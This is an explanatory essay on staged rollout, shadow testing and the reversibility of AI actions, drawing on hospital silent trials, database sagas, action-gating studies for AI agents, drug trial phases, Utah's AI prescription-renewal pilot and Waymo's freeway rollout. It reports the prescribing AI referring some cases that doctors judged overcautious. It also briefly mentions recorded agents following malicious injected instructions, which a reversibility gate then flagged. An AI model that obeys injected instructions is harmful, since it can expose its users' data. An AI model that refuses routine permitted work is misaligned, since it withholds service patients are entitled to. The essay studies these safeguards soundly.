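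Doctors also don't choose treatments at random. They may give fluids to the patients who look worst, and if the records don't show how a patient looked, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. A series of decisions makes the shortage of data much worse. If a dosing program makes ten decisions during a hospital stay, and doctors make the same choice half the time at each one, only one stay in 1,024 will match the program throughout, so 10,000 stays would provide about ten useful records.

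A silent trial can at least count how often this happens. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), on choosing drugs for an irregular heartbeat, recommends recording how often "unsupported patients" appear, which presumably means patients unlike those in the model's data. If one patient in five is unsupported, the developers know they have no evidence about how the system behaves for a fifth of patients.

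Sometimes the outcome itself is missing because nobody looked for it. Joshi and colleagues discuss models that detect heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Doctors can confirm the disease only with an ultrasound scan of the heart, which costs about 20 times as much, so the true answer is known only for patients whom a doctor chose to scan. If the model runs silently on everyone else, nobody can score its predictions. A fairly simple remedy here is to scan a random sample of those other patients. This goes a little beyond a silent trial but puts patients at very little risk.

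### Staff who can see the output

A hospital cannot calculate the effect of an alert from the treatment's effectiveness alone, because the effect also depends on what staff do when they see the alert. If staff acted on only 30% of the sepsis alerts, a treatment that could prevent half of the shocks would prevent 12 instead of 40.

Staff may also trust a system too much. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after its development. One documented a probable case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over other evidence. Another found that AI help with brain scans improved doctors' average performance but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. Silent trials of these systems would have missed both effects because the doctors would not have seen the AI's suggestions.

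The system can also affect patients it does not flag. Prioritizing 22% of chest X-rays delays the other 78% unless radiologists work faster, and Bramley and colleagues acknowledge that the delay could harm people with other diseases. The silent deployment could not measure this delay because it did not change the order of the queue.

### Cars that predict while a person drives

Carmakers run new driving software in shadow mode while a human drives. At Tesla's investor presentation in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's director of AI, described a program that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. The program made predictions in customers' cars without affecting the driving, the cars reported the cases it got wrong, and engineers used them to retrain it.

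This is a good use of shadow mode. The other driver doesn't know about the prediction, so it can't affect whether he cuts in, and a few seconds later the camera shows whether he did. But Karpathy's account is the company's own and came without error rates. It also describes a program that predicts, which is much easier to test silently than one that steers.

Suppose software in shadow mode would have braked gently, at 3 metres per second squared, where the human driver did not. Two seconds later its car would have been 6 metres behind the real one, and the driver behind might have braked or changed lanes. The cameras record only what followed from the human's choice, so engineers can compare the two decisions at the moment they diverge but can't see how the software's choice would have turned out. The software also never has to recover from its own mistakes, because the human's driving determines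 every situation it encounters. A controller running in shadow mode at a chemical plant has the same limitations.

### Faults that need a live trial

Shadow mode can rule out some faults, within the limits of the rule of three. Other faults can appear only in live use or in a simulator already checked against live use.

| Fault | What shadow mode can establish |
|---|---|
| Crashes, late or missing data, unreadable files | Rules them out for the conditions it has met |
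| Too many alerts | Counts them directly |
| Wrong predictions of events that present care does not alter | Rules them out if someone later checks the true answer |
| A recommended action that is useless or harmful | Gives an estimate only where staff already take that action fairly often |
| Staff who ignore the output or trust it too much | Nothing |
| Errors that build up through the system's own actions | Almost nothing |

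The live trial needs a comparison group. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding the output for randomly chosen patients, which measures the effect cleanly but becomes hard to defend once staff rely on the system. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not, but concede that such a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

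The size of the trial depends heavily on how often staff act on the alerts. By the approximation that Xia and colleagues use for software, detecting a fall in shocks from 10% to 6% takes about 900 patients in each group. If staff act on only 30% of alerts, the rate falls only to 8.8%, and the trial needs about 10,000 patients in each group. Assigning whole wards would require even more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

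Few developers get that far. HealthDay (2026) reports that researchers analysed 1,357 AI medical devices that the US regulator had authorised by December 2025 and found that only three had been through an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

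## Which physical actions can be undone, and what is it worth to keep them undoable?

A live trial lets an AI act on patients or machines, and some of its actions will be mistakes. A small stage limits the number of mistakes, but repairing them is a separate problem. It involves the fourth assumption, that restoring the old version restores the situation. Database engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s and stopped trying to restore the old situation exactly.

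### Cancelling a booking without rewinding the database

A database normally treats a job as a transaction, which either finishes completely or leaves no trace. While the job runs, the database locks the records it uses. If the job takes hours, everyone else who needs those records has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, and writing a compensating transaction, C, for each. If the job fails after step *j*, the system works backwards:

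T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

In the airline example in *Sagas*, a job that reserves three of five seats and then fails has to cancel the three. Suppose one of the flights had 80 bookings when the job began, and six other customers have booked since. Writing "80" back into the database would leave those six out of the count, so the compensating step has to subtract one from the current number. *Sagas* describes this as undoing an action "from a semantic point of view", and *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) adds that other people's later work should survive the undoing.

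Some actions are harder to compensate for than others. A second letter can explain a mistake in the first, and a bank can stop a cheque, but Garcia-Molina and Salem doubt that anything can undo the firing of a missile. A compensating step can also fail, and running it again will probably produce the same error. For such failures, they suggest preparing an alternative procedure or calling a programmer. The programmer can take some time because the unfinished job no longer locks any database records, but a half-finished chemical reaction is harder to leave waiting.

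They also describe forward recovery, in which the system finishes the job instead of reversing it. This may matter more for machines than for databases. If a surgical robot fails halfway through replacing a heart valve, the old valve can't be restored, so a surgeon has to complete the operation. The robot's rollback plan therefore has to include a surgeon as well as an earlier version of the software.

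### Five classes and a gate

In 2026, several groups applied these ideas to AI agents that send messages, edit files and change databases by calling software tools. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes.

| Class | Condition | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or used the change | Act, then notify someone |
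| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent state at a limited cost | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A call has the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. A software gate checks the class before the agent acts. In the version Waghmare and Sufi tested, the gate requests approval for R2 and above and leaves R0 and R1 to existing rules. An operator can move some actions down to R1 by saving the state beforehand. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class.

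*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. It has no separate class for actions that are merely hard to recover from. Its reversible class requires only that an exact inverse exists, which is less strict than Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for R1.

The idempotent class fits machines poorly. Formally, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but Zhai and colleagues treat such actions as changing nothing and therefore never needing to be undone. Closing a valve is idempotent because closing it again makes no difference, yet the first closing may have stopped the cooling water.

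Their central argument carries over better. Once an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what its user wants, no further planning can fully satisfy the user. Designers can still change the agent's available actions, for example by adding a way to cancel, or move irreversible steps to the end of a job. In tests with simulated tools, an algorithm that went back only as far as the first conflict did about as well as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

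Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools, and Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 31 tools the registry listed as restorable, the review left one in that class and moved the other 30 up. This suggests that it is easy to label tools "restorable" too freely, though the evidence isn't independent.

### What simple undo destroyed

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing worked. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the system then restored the saved copy. This erased both the agent's edit and the second writer's work in all four trials. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit preserved the second writer's work in all four. When both had changed the same line, this procedure stopped and left the file as it was.

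Two other experiments went wrong in similar ways:

- An agent created a database table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, and the new row was gone.
- In Git, a program that records successive versions of code, undoing the latest change after a colleague had added one took the colleague's change off the branch and left the agent's in place.

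The usual check on a rollback is to compare the restored state with the original. The database trial would have passed this check because the later work was missing, which made the two states match exactly.

Hospitals could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a faulty dosing program raises a patient's infusion from 8 to 10 millilitres an hour, and a nurse then lowers it to 6 because the patient's blood pressure has fallen. A rollback to the recorded setting of 8 would remove the program's error but also override the nurse's change.

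An undo procedure needs testing under the conditions in which people will use it. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser trials, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates ordinary applications and tells users which steps it can reverse. Its restore function recovered the earlier state in four of six trials. Six trials are very few, but they took place entirely on screens, where undoing ought to be easiest.

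### How long a physical action stays reversible

Waghmare and Sufi put changes in physical state in R3, a sensible default for an office assistant that occasionally unlocks a door. But nearly everything a robot does changes its physical surroundings, so the suggested rule would require human approval for almost every movement. Applying the five definitions to individual actions is more useful. The classes below are illustrations, not test results.

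| Action | If someone responds early | If the response comes late | Who bears the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a cooling valve | Reopen it (R1) | Replace a spoiled batch (R2), or face an explosion (R4) | The owner, then workers and neighbours |
| Giving too much of an opioid | Give an antidote and monitor breathing (R2) | Brain damage from lack of oxygen (R4) | The patient |
| Cutting tissue | Stitch a small cut, which leaves a scar (R2) | After removal of a healthy kidney, perhaps a transplant (R3), otherwise nothing (R4) | The patient, and possibly a donor |
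| Releasing an organism that reproduces | Collect or kill it in a sealed room (R2) | No practical way to recover it once it has spread (R4) | People who never agreed to the release |

The valve can reopen in every case, but reopening it stops helping after a while. Suppose a vessel holds a reaction at 60°C and warms by 2°C a minute without cooling. The batch spoils at 80°C, and at 100°C the reaction runs out of control. The operators have 10 minutes to save the batch and 20 to save the plant. An action is reversible in practice only if

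time to notice + time to decide + time for the remedy to work < time until the damage is permanent

If the alarm takes three minutes to sound, the operator takes four to decide and restoring cooling takes one, the total is eight minutes and the batch survives. If the operator takes ten minutes to decide, the total is 14 and the batch is lost. The AI's action is the same in both cases, but its reversibility class depends on the people and instruments around it. A company could therefore make an action less reversible by cutting the night shift.

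The inequality also connects the fourth assumption to the second, that harm shows within the observation period. If the first sign of harm comes after the damage is permanent, an antidote is useless even if the hospital has plenty of it. This makes delayed harms dangerous, as does the number of people they reach.

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable if the difference that remains after the remedy is acceptable to the principal, the party whose authority is being used. If a logging company's machine fells a neighbour's oaks, the company is the principal, and it may find the market price of the timber an acceptable remedy even if the neighbour wanted to keep the oaks. A remedy can also take something from a third party, as when one patient is compensated with a kidney from someone else. It seems better to let the person who bears the loss decide whether an action is compensable,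 and to treat the action as irreversible when nobody can ask that person.

The classes also cover only actions that go as intended. Waghmare and Sufi leave malfunctions out of their model, but a robot's designers have to account for them. A robot can undo moving a glass flask across a bench by moving it back, but not if its gripper slips and the flask breaks.

### Severe reversible actions, and small ones that add up

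Operators need limits based on how bad an outcome could be, as well as on whether it can be undone. Suppose a program sets a patient's pain relief too low, and a nurse corrects it six hours later. The patient recovers with no lasting injury, so the action was reversible by any test of the patient's later condition, but the patient was in agony until the correction. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about compensable actions, which can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. Drilling a hole in scrap metal is irreversible but hardly matters. A gate that checked only reversibility would stop the drilling and might allow the pain relief setting.

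Small reversible actions can add up to an irreversible result. Suppose an AI controls irrigation wells that share an underground water source. Rain would raise the water level by 3 centimetres a day, and each well lowers it by 0.1. Thirty wells leave the level unchanged. With 50 wells, it falls by 2 centimetres a day. If the clay between the water-bearing layers compresses permanently after a fall of 10 metres, the AI has 500 days. In general,

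days until permanent damage = margin / (number of units × daily effect of each − daily recovery)

Resting the wells would make up for any single day's pumping, so a gate that checked each day separately would approve all 500.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, scores each step from 0 to 1, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step. One irreversible step therefore brings the whole score to zero, which is a sensible precaution. But the score doesn't account for small losses that add up, so 500 days of pumping that each score 0.95 also score 0.95 together. It also ignores how the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. If ten undo steps each have an independent 95% chance of working, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

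Waghmare and Sufi's gate can take some account of earlier actions. It normally treats a web page request as harmless, but once the agent has read data, the same request counts as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination, because the request could send the data out. In recordings of agents that had followed malicious instructions, this version flagged the harmful action in all 29 cases the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for a simple rule about reading and writing. The whole difference came from how the researchers classified web requests. To account for earlier pumping in the same way, a gate for irrigation wells would need a running total of the water pumped and a rough estimate of when the clay compresses.

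Gates also have drawbacks. Kang and colleagues tested their gate with six AI models on three kinds of customer-service task, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task. Those scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, so it may still be worth using, but an operator under pressure might switch it off because of results like these.

### The value of waiting when waiting brings information

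Keeping an action reversible usually costs something, and economists have a way to calculate when that cost is worth paying. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) developed the argument using decisions about natural environments, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with two periods. In the first, an owner can develop a piece of land or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know whether the land is worth more developed or wild.

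An owner who waits can choose the better use after learning the answer. An owner who ignores this possibility would compare only the average value of each use. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(wild, developed)] − max(E[wild], E[developed])

Here E means the average over what might turn out to be true. The option value is never negative, because an informed owner can always make the choice that an uninformed owner would have made. It can be positive even if the owner doesn't dislike risk. It is zero if waiting brings no information.

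Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 80 with probability 0.1. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1

Waiting reveals which case is true but reduces the gain to 8. If the news is bad, nobody acts, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2

Waiting is better than acting now only because of what can be learned in the meantime. Without new information, acting later would be worth −0.8, compared with 1 for acting now and 0 for never acting, so there would be no reason to wait.

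Now suppose that the action is reversible, and that a bad result followed by a reversal costs 5 in total. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5

Reversibility raises the value of acting now by 7.5. However, acting now with the option to reverse is worth only 1.3 more than waiting, so making the action reversible is worth at most 1.3 to anyone who could wait instead. Acting now is still better than waiting as long as the combined loss from a bad result and its reversal is below 18.

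The reversal also has to work. If it works with probability *r* and otherwise the full 80 is lost, acting now is worth 1 + 7.5*r*. That exceeds the 7.2 from waiting only if *r* is above about 83%. At the four-in-six success rate of Yang and colleagues' restore function, acting now would be worth 6, so waiting would be better.

If the operator receives the gains but someone else bears the losses, acting now is worth 9 to the operator and waiting is worth 7.2. The operator then has no financial reason to wait or to pay for reversibility.

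### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can be irreversible too. A patient who goes untreated may die before the evidence arrives, and even a brief pause for approval can be harmful. When Waghmare and Sufi's careful undo procedure met a conflict, it stopped, and the file stayed as it was. But a vessel that is heating up keeps getting hotter during a pause, so plants and robots need a safe state to enter when nobody can decide in time.

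The objection is correct, and the same arithmetic can include it. Suppose the action is a treatment, and a patient who waits has a probability *d* of dying, also counted as a loss of 80, which immediate treatment would remove. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *d*) × 7.2 − *d* × 80 = 7.2 − 87.2*d*

At *d* = 7% this falls to about 1, the value of acting now with no way to reverse it. A patient whose risk of dying during the wait is higher than that should have the treatment immediately, despite the one-in-ten chance of serious harm. The case for acting is stronger if the treatment is reversible. The OECD similarly notes, in its account of option value in cost-benefit analysis, that both benefits and costs can be irreversible. The argument therefore supports keeping whichever option is more valuable, which sometimes means treating now because the patient could die during the wait.

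The argument for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Shadow mode can supply some information without anyone acting on the model's advice, but evidence that the advice helps patients comes only from following it. If everyone waits for that evidence before following the advice, it will never arrive, and the wait will bring no benefit to offset any deaths during the delay.

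Arrow and Fisher's owner had only two choices, to develop the land or leave it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to change when development can be partial, and a staged rollout is partial by design. Suppose 1,000 patients could receive the treatment, and the 10% doubt is about whether this version harms everyone who gets it. Treating all of them now is worth 1,000 × 1 = 1,000. Treating ten, learning the answer and then treating the other 990 only if the news is good is worth

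10 × 1 + 990 × 7.2 = 7,138

Trying a new version on ten patients first means that, if it is harmful, ten suffer instead of 1,000. This benefit depends on the harm showing up in those ten, which it won't if it is rare or takes years to appear. It also depends on the patients sharing the same risk. If the treatment instead harms one patient in ten at random, doctors can predict almost nothing about the eleventh patient from a good result in the first ten, and they need a way to tell which patients it will harm.

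## How does medicine stage treatments that cannot be taken back?

A doctor can stop giving a drug but usually cannot remove the dose a patient has already had. Drug developers therefore limit harm in advance by controlling how many people receive a new drug, how much each person gets and how long they wait before treating the next person. Utah is using a similar approach for an AI that renews prescriptions.

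### Drug trials as a staged rollout

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes four phases of human testing. The last column applies the rule of three to the largest group in each phase, taking "several hundred" as 300.

| Phase | People | Usual length | Main question | Rate of harm a clean record could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Which doses are safe? | 3% |
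| 2 | Up to several hundred | Months to 2 years | Does the drug seem to work? | 1% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Does it work well enough to justify its side effects? | 0.1% |
| 4, after approval | Thousands | Open-ended | Does it cause rare or late harm? | Below 0.1% |

The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. At those rates, only about 6% pass all three phases, whereas a software team usually expects a canary release to pass.

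Phase 3 matters because a drug can improve an early indicator and still kill people. In the 1980s, doctors gave flecainide and a similar drug to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A large trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. By 1989, 7.7% of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those on the placebo, and the researchers stopped giving the drugs.

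Exposure in a drug trial also depends on the dose. Researchers start with a small dose and raise it only if the previous group stays well. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to dose is probably how much it can do without a doctor's approval.

### Six men in just over an hour

In March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to activate immune cells. Six received the drug and two a placebo. The dose looked cautious because monkeys had tolerated one 500 times larger. Staff started the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last began about 70 minutes after the first.

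Symptoms began about an hour after each dose. By the time the staff could recognise the first man's reaction, it was too late to protect most of the others. All six men who received the drug became critically ill within a day as their immune systems attacked their own organs. They survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers. If the staff had waited a day after the first active dose, only one man would have fallen ill.

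The European Medicines Agency responded with guidance in 2007. For high-risk drugs, it recommends giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough to see any reaction before treating anyone else. It also recommends choosing the starting dose by considering both what animals can tolerate and the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans.

In a French trial in 2016, volunteers took the same drug every day, and the harm appeared only after several doses. One man in the highest-dose group went to hospital on the fifth day, and the other five in his group received another dose the next morning. The first man died, and most of the others had neurological symptoms. A one-day wait after the first dose would not have revealed the problem, but a rule to stop dosing whenever a volunteer went to hospital would have spared the other five their last dose.

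A software canary normally exposes its whole first group at once, and the London trial did nearly the same. A hospital testing a dosing program could start with one patient, wait until the drug has had time to act, and then add the others. This would add little delay if the first stage is small.

### Utah's three phases

Doctronic, an American health company, runs an AI chatbot that renews existing prescriptions. Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules during a trial. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

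A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review of the AI's decisions | Serious-error rate still possible if every case so far is clean |
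|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both phases |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% each month, afterwards | Depends on how many cases doctors review |

The last column counts one renewal per patient. Doctronic's founders said that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year (Nolan, 2026, *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*). Among 20,000 patients, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors, and a rate of 0.24% would mean 48.

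Sources disagree about how to count the 250 cases that doctors must review. Nolan reports that the requirement covers the first 250 renewals in each medication category. A state spokesperson similarly told MedPage Today that it covers 250 prescriptions in each medication class, according to a repost by Awesome Capital (2026). The signed agreement, which is the better authority, specifies 250 patients in total. It allows the office's director to amend the plan in writing, so the state may have tightened the rule later.

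The drug list has at least nine classes, so reviewing 250 renewals in each would require at least 2,250 reviews. Under the signed version, all 250 patients could be taking blood pressure tablets, and doctors might learn nothing about how the AI handles blood thinners before phase two.

Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, which is a much stronger safeguard.

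Phase three relies on sampling, which is slow to find rare errors. If doctors review a random 5% of renewals, the AI has to make 14 harmful ones before the doctors have an even chance of seeing one. At 10%, it has to make seven. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal a problem sooner. But the phases are based on patient numbers and have no minimum length. All 250 people could receive 90-day supplies in one week, and phase two could begin before most of them had taken their tablets.

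The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no passing score. Utah's officials will have to decide, after seeing the results, what counts as safe enough.

### Excluded drugs and difficult cases

The drug list is Utah's main limit on how much harm a mistake could do. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it contains about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems incomplete, because the original list included flecainide, certain blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The same memo recommends requiring up-to-date laboratory results for the blood thinners and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone.

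The AI must refer a case to a doctor if the request falls outside its guidelines, the information conflicts, the patient's condition suggests a complication, or there is a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time. The referral rule protects patients only if the AI recognises that a case is difficult. If a patient forgets to mention black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, the AI might not involve a doctor.

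### What 91% agreement means

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%.

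A second doctor reviewed that 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
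| Recommended renewal | Neither was satisfied | 22 |
| Referred to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Referred to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was overcautious | 87 |

The 91% is the better measure of how often doctors agree with the AI. The 97% includes a second doctor's review whenever the first disagrees with the AI, but no second doctor checks the renewals that the first one approved, so the second review can only raise the figure. A third figure, 99.2%, has little to do with renewals. Doctronic cites it in the agreement from a study of treatment plans for 500 urgent-care patients. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that company scientists wrote the study and nobody reviewed it independently.

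Even complete agreement would not show that the renewals were safe, because the doctors judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask an important question, the doctor could easily make the same mistake. Finding such errors requires someone to interview a sample of patients separately, or to compare the AI's notes with their full medical records.

The comparison still helps find errors that a doctor can see. The state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the pilot, says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported by then as minor to moderate risks at most. An outside security test found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the AI, but officials judged that these were unlikely to harm typical users.

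### Physicians' objections and the state's replies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of it only after launch, and argued that each refill is a clinical decision, since a patient can stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years without a proper reassessment. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a doctor approves every renewal in phase one and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time.

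This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the later phases, when pharmacies will receive prescriptions that no doctor has checked. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to that change. Cancelling the pilot would protect future patients, but not those who have already taken the tablets.

Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Inquirer that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. He gave the example of a blood thinner, which becomes dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. In its May memo, the office accepts much of this concern. It proposes removing flecainide and similar drugs, asking about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal, limiting the first supply to 30 days and requiring a doctor's visit at about day 90. This would give risky drugs their own observation period, which seems better than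 one schedule for the whole list.

The office also argues that ordinary care is less thorough than the objections imply. Doctors often approve refills from a queue without a detailed review, and Utah already lets pharmacists issue some emergency refills from pharmacy records alone. Researchers have linked missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year, so delays also harm patients. But the office concedes that pharmacists usually speak to the patient in person, and that missing records matter most for the long-term illnesses in the pilot.

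The comparison with ordinary care is fair, but nobody yet knows how many missed doses the AI prevents. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost, and a faster renewal does not make a drug cheaper. The state acknowledged on its pilot page that it had no robust evidence of benefits. The American College of Physicians also points out that a refill request may be a sign of a worsening illness, which an automated renewal could miss.

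Another objection was about who pays when something goes wrong. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The memo proposes removing the disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap, which would give Doctronic a reason to care about losses that would otherwise fall on patients.

### The pilot now, and the independent review

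In October 2026, about nine months into the pilot, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The state has therefore moved more slowly than a count of 250 patients might suggest. Doctronic had told the Inquirer in July that it expected to fully automate refills soon.

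The state has also answered an objection from Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, that there were no plans for an independent evaluation (Stanford Health Policy, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). An outside evaluation has since begun and will include checking the reported data, according to slides for the board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*). The published percentages, though, come from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors.

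Officials seem to have learned from the dispute in designing newer pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand and for the next 400 afterwards, and then check at least 10% a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Even if doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the error rate could still be 3%, but the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a small first stage is reasonable. Two other companies need written approval before they can reduce human oversight. HealthDay also reports that the state has dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list.

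### Approving future updates in advance

Drug companies rarely change a drug after its trials, but AI developers often change their models. Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors had judged some referrals overcautious. A less cautious version might well make more dangerous mistakes, but under the agreement, the count of 250 patients does not restart for a new version.

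The FDA has a procedure for updates to the medical devices it authorises, including software. A developer normally needs a new review before making a significant change. Since December 2022, US law has also let developers submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the original device. Its guidance for AI asks for three parts:

- a description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner
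- a protocol for making and testing them, including the scores that a new version must reach
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the developer will control the risks

The developer then doesn't need another review to release a version that meets the plan. The approval doesn't cover a version that fails the tests or goes beyond the plan.

This gives the developer a stop rule in advance, which Utah's agreement lacks. But if developers can keep trying until a model passes, a harmful one may pass by luck. If each harmful model has a 5% chance of passing and a developer independently tests 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The plan should limit repeated attempts or make the test stricter after each one. The FDA told the Inquirer's reporter that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, so none of this currently applies to Doctronic.

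A plan for the AI model can also miss faults in the software around it. In 2024 Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump, which adjusts insulin doses automatically. A fault made the app crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant Bluetooth communication drained the pump's battery. Pumps could then shut down sooner than users expected and stop delivering insulin. An insulin pump has no safe off state, because a person who depends on it can become dangerously ill within hours without insulin.

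The FDA put the recall, which covered about 86,000 devices, in its most serious class. Tandem had received 224 reports of injury by mid-April, with no deaths. It fixed the app with another update.

The 224 reports amount to about one injury for every 380 devices. At that rate, a canary release to 1,000 users would have had a 93% chance of including at least one injury over the same length of use. But the battery drain came before the harm, so engineers could have measured it without waiting for an injury, by comparing pumps used with the old and new versions of the app.

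## What happened when Waymo rolled out freeway driving, withdrew it and tried again?

Waymo owns all of its robotaxis, so it can update them without waiting for customers to install anything. It can also keep the cars off certain roads while they still run elsewhere. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the company introduced freeway driving in stages, suspended it after a series of mistakes, changed the software, resumed freeway driving and had to suspend it again.

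### Freeways open, and thirteen cars enter closed lanes

Freeway rides began on November 12, 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo offered them first to riders who had opted in to new features. The company then added riders gradually. FOX 11 tried to book a freeway ride early in the rollout and couldn't, according to its report *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. Only passengers were asked to opt in, although the rollout also exposed road crews to risk.

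Waymo knew about the hazard at launch. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, told reporters then that collisions are more severe at freeway speeds and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. He said Waymo had studied these cases and made sure its software could handle them all.

The first known mistakes came five months later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, documents them in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving only in Phoenix while it worked on the problem, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

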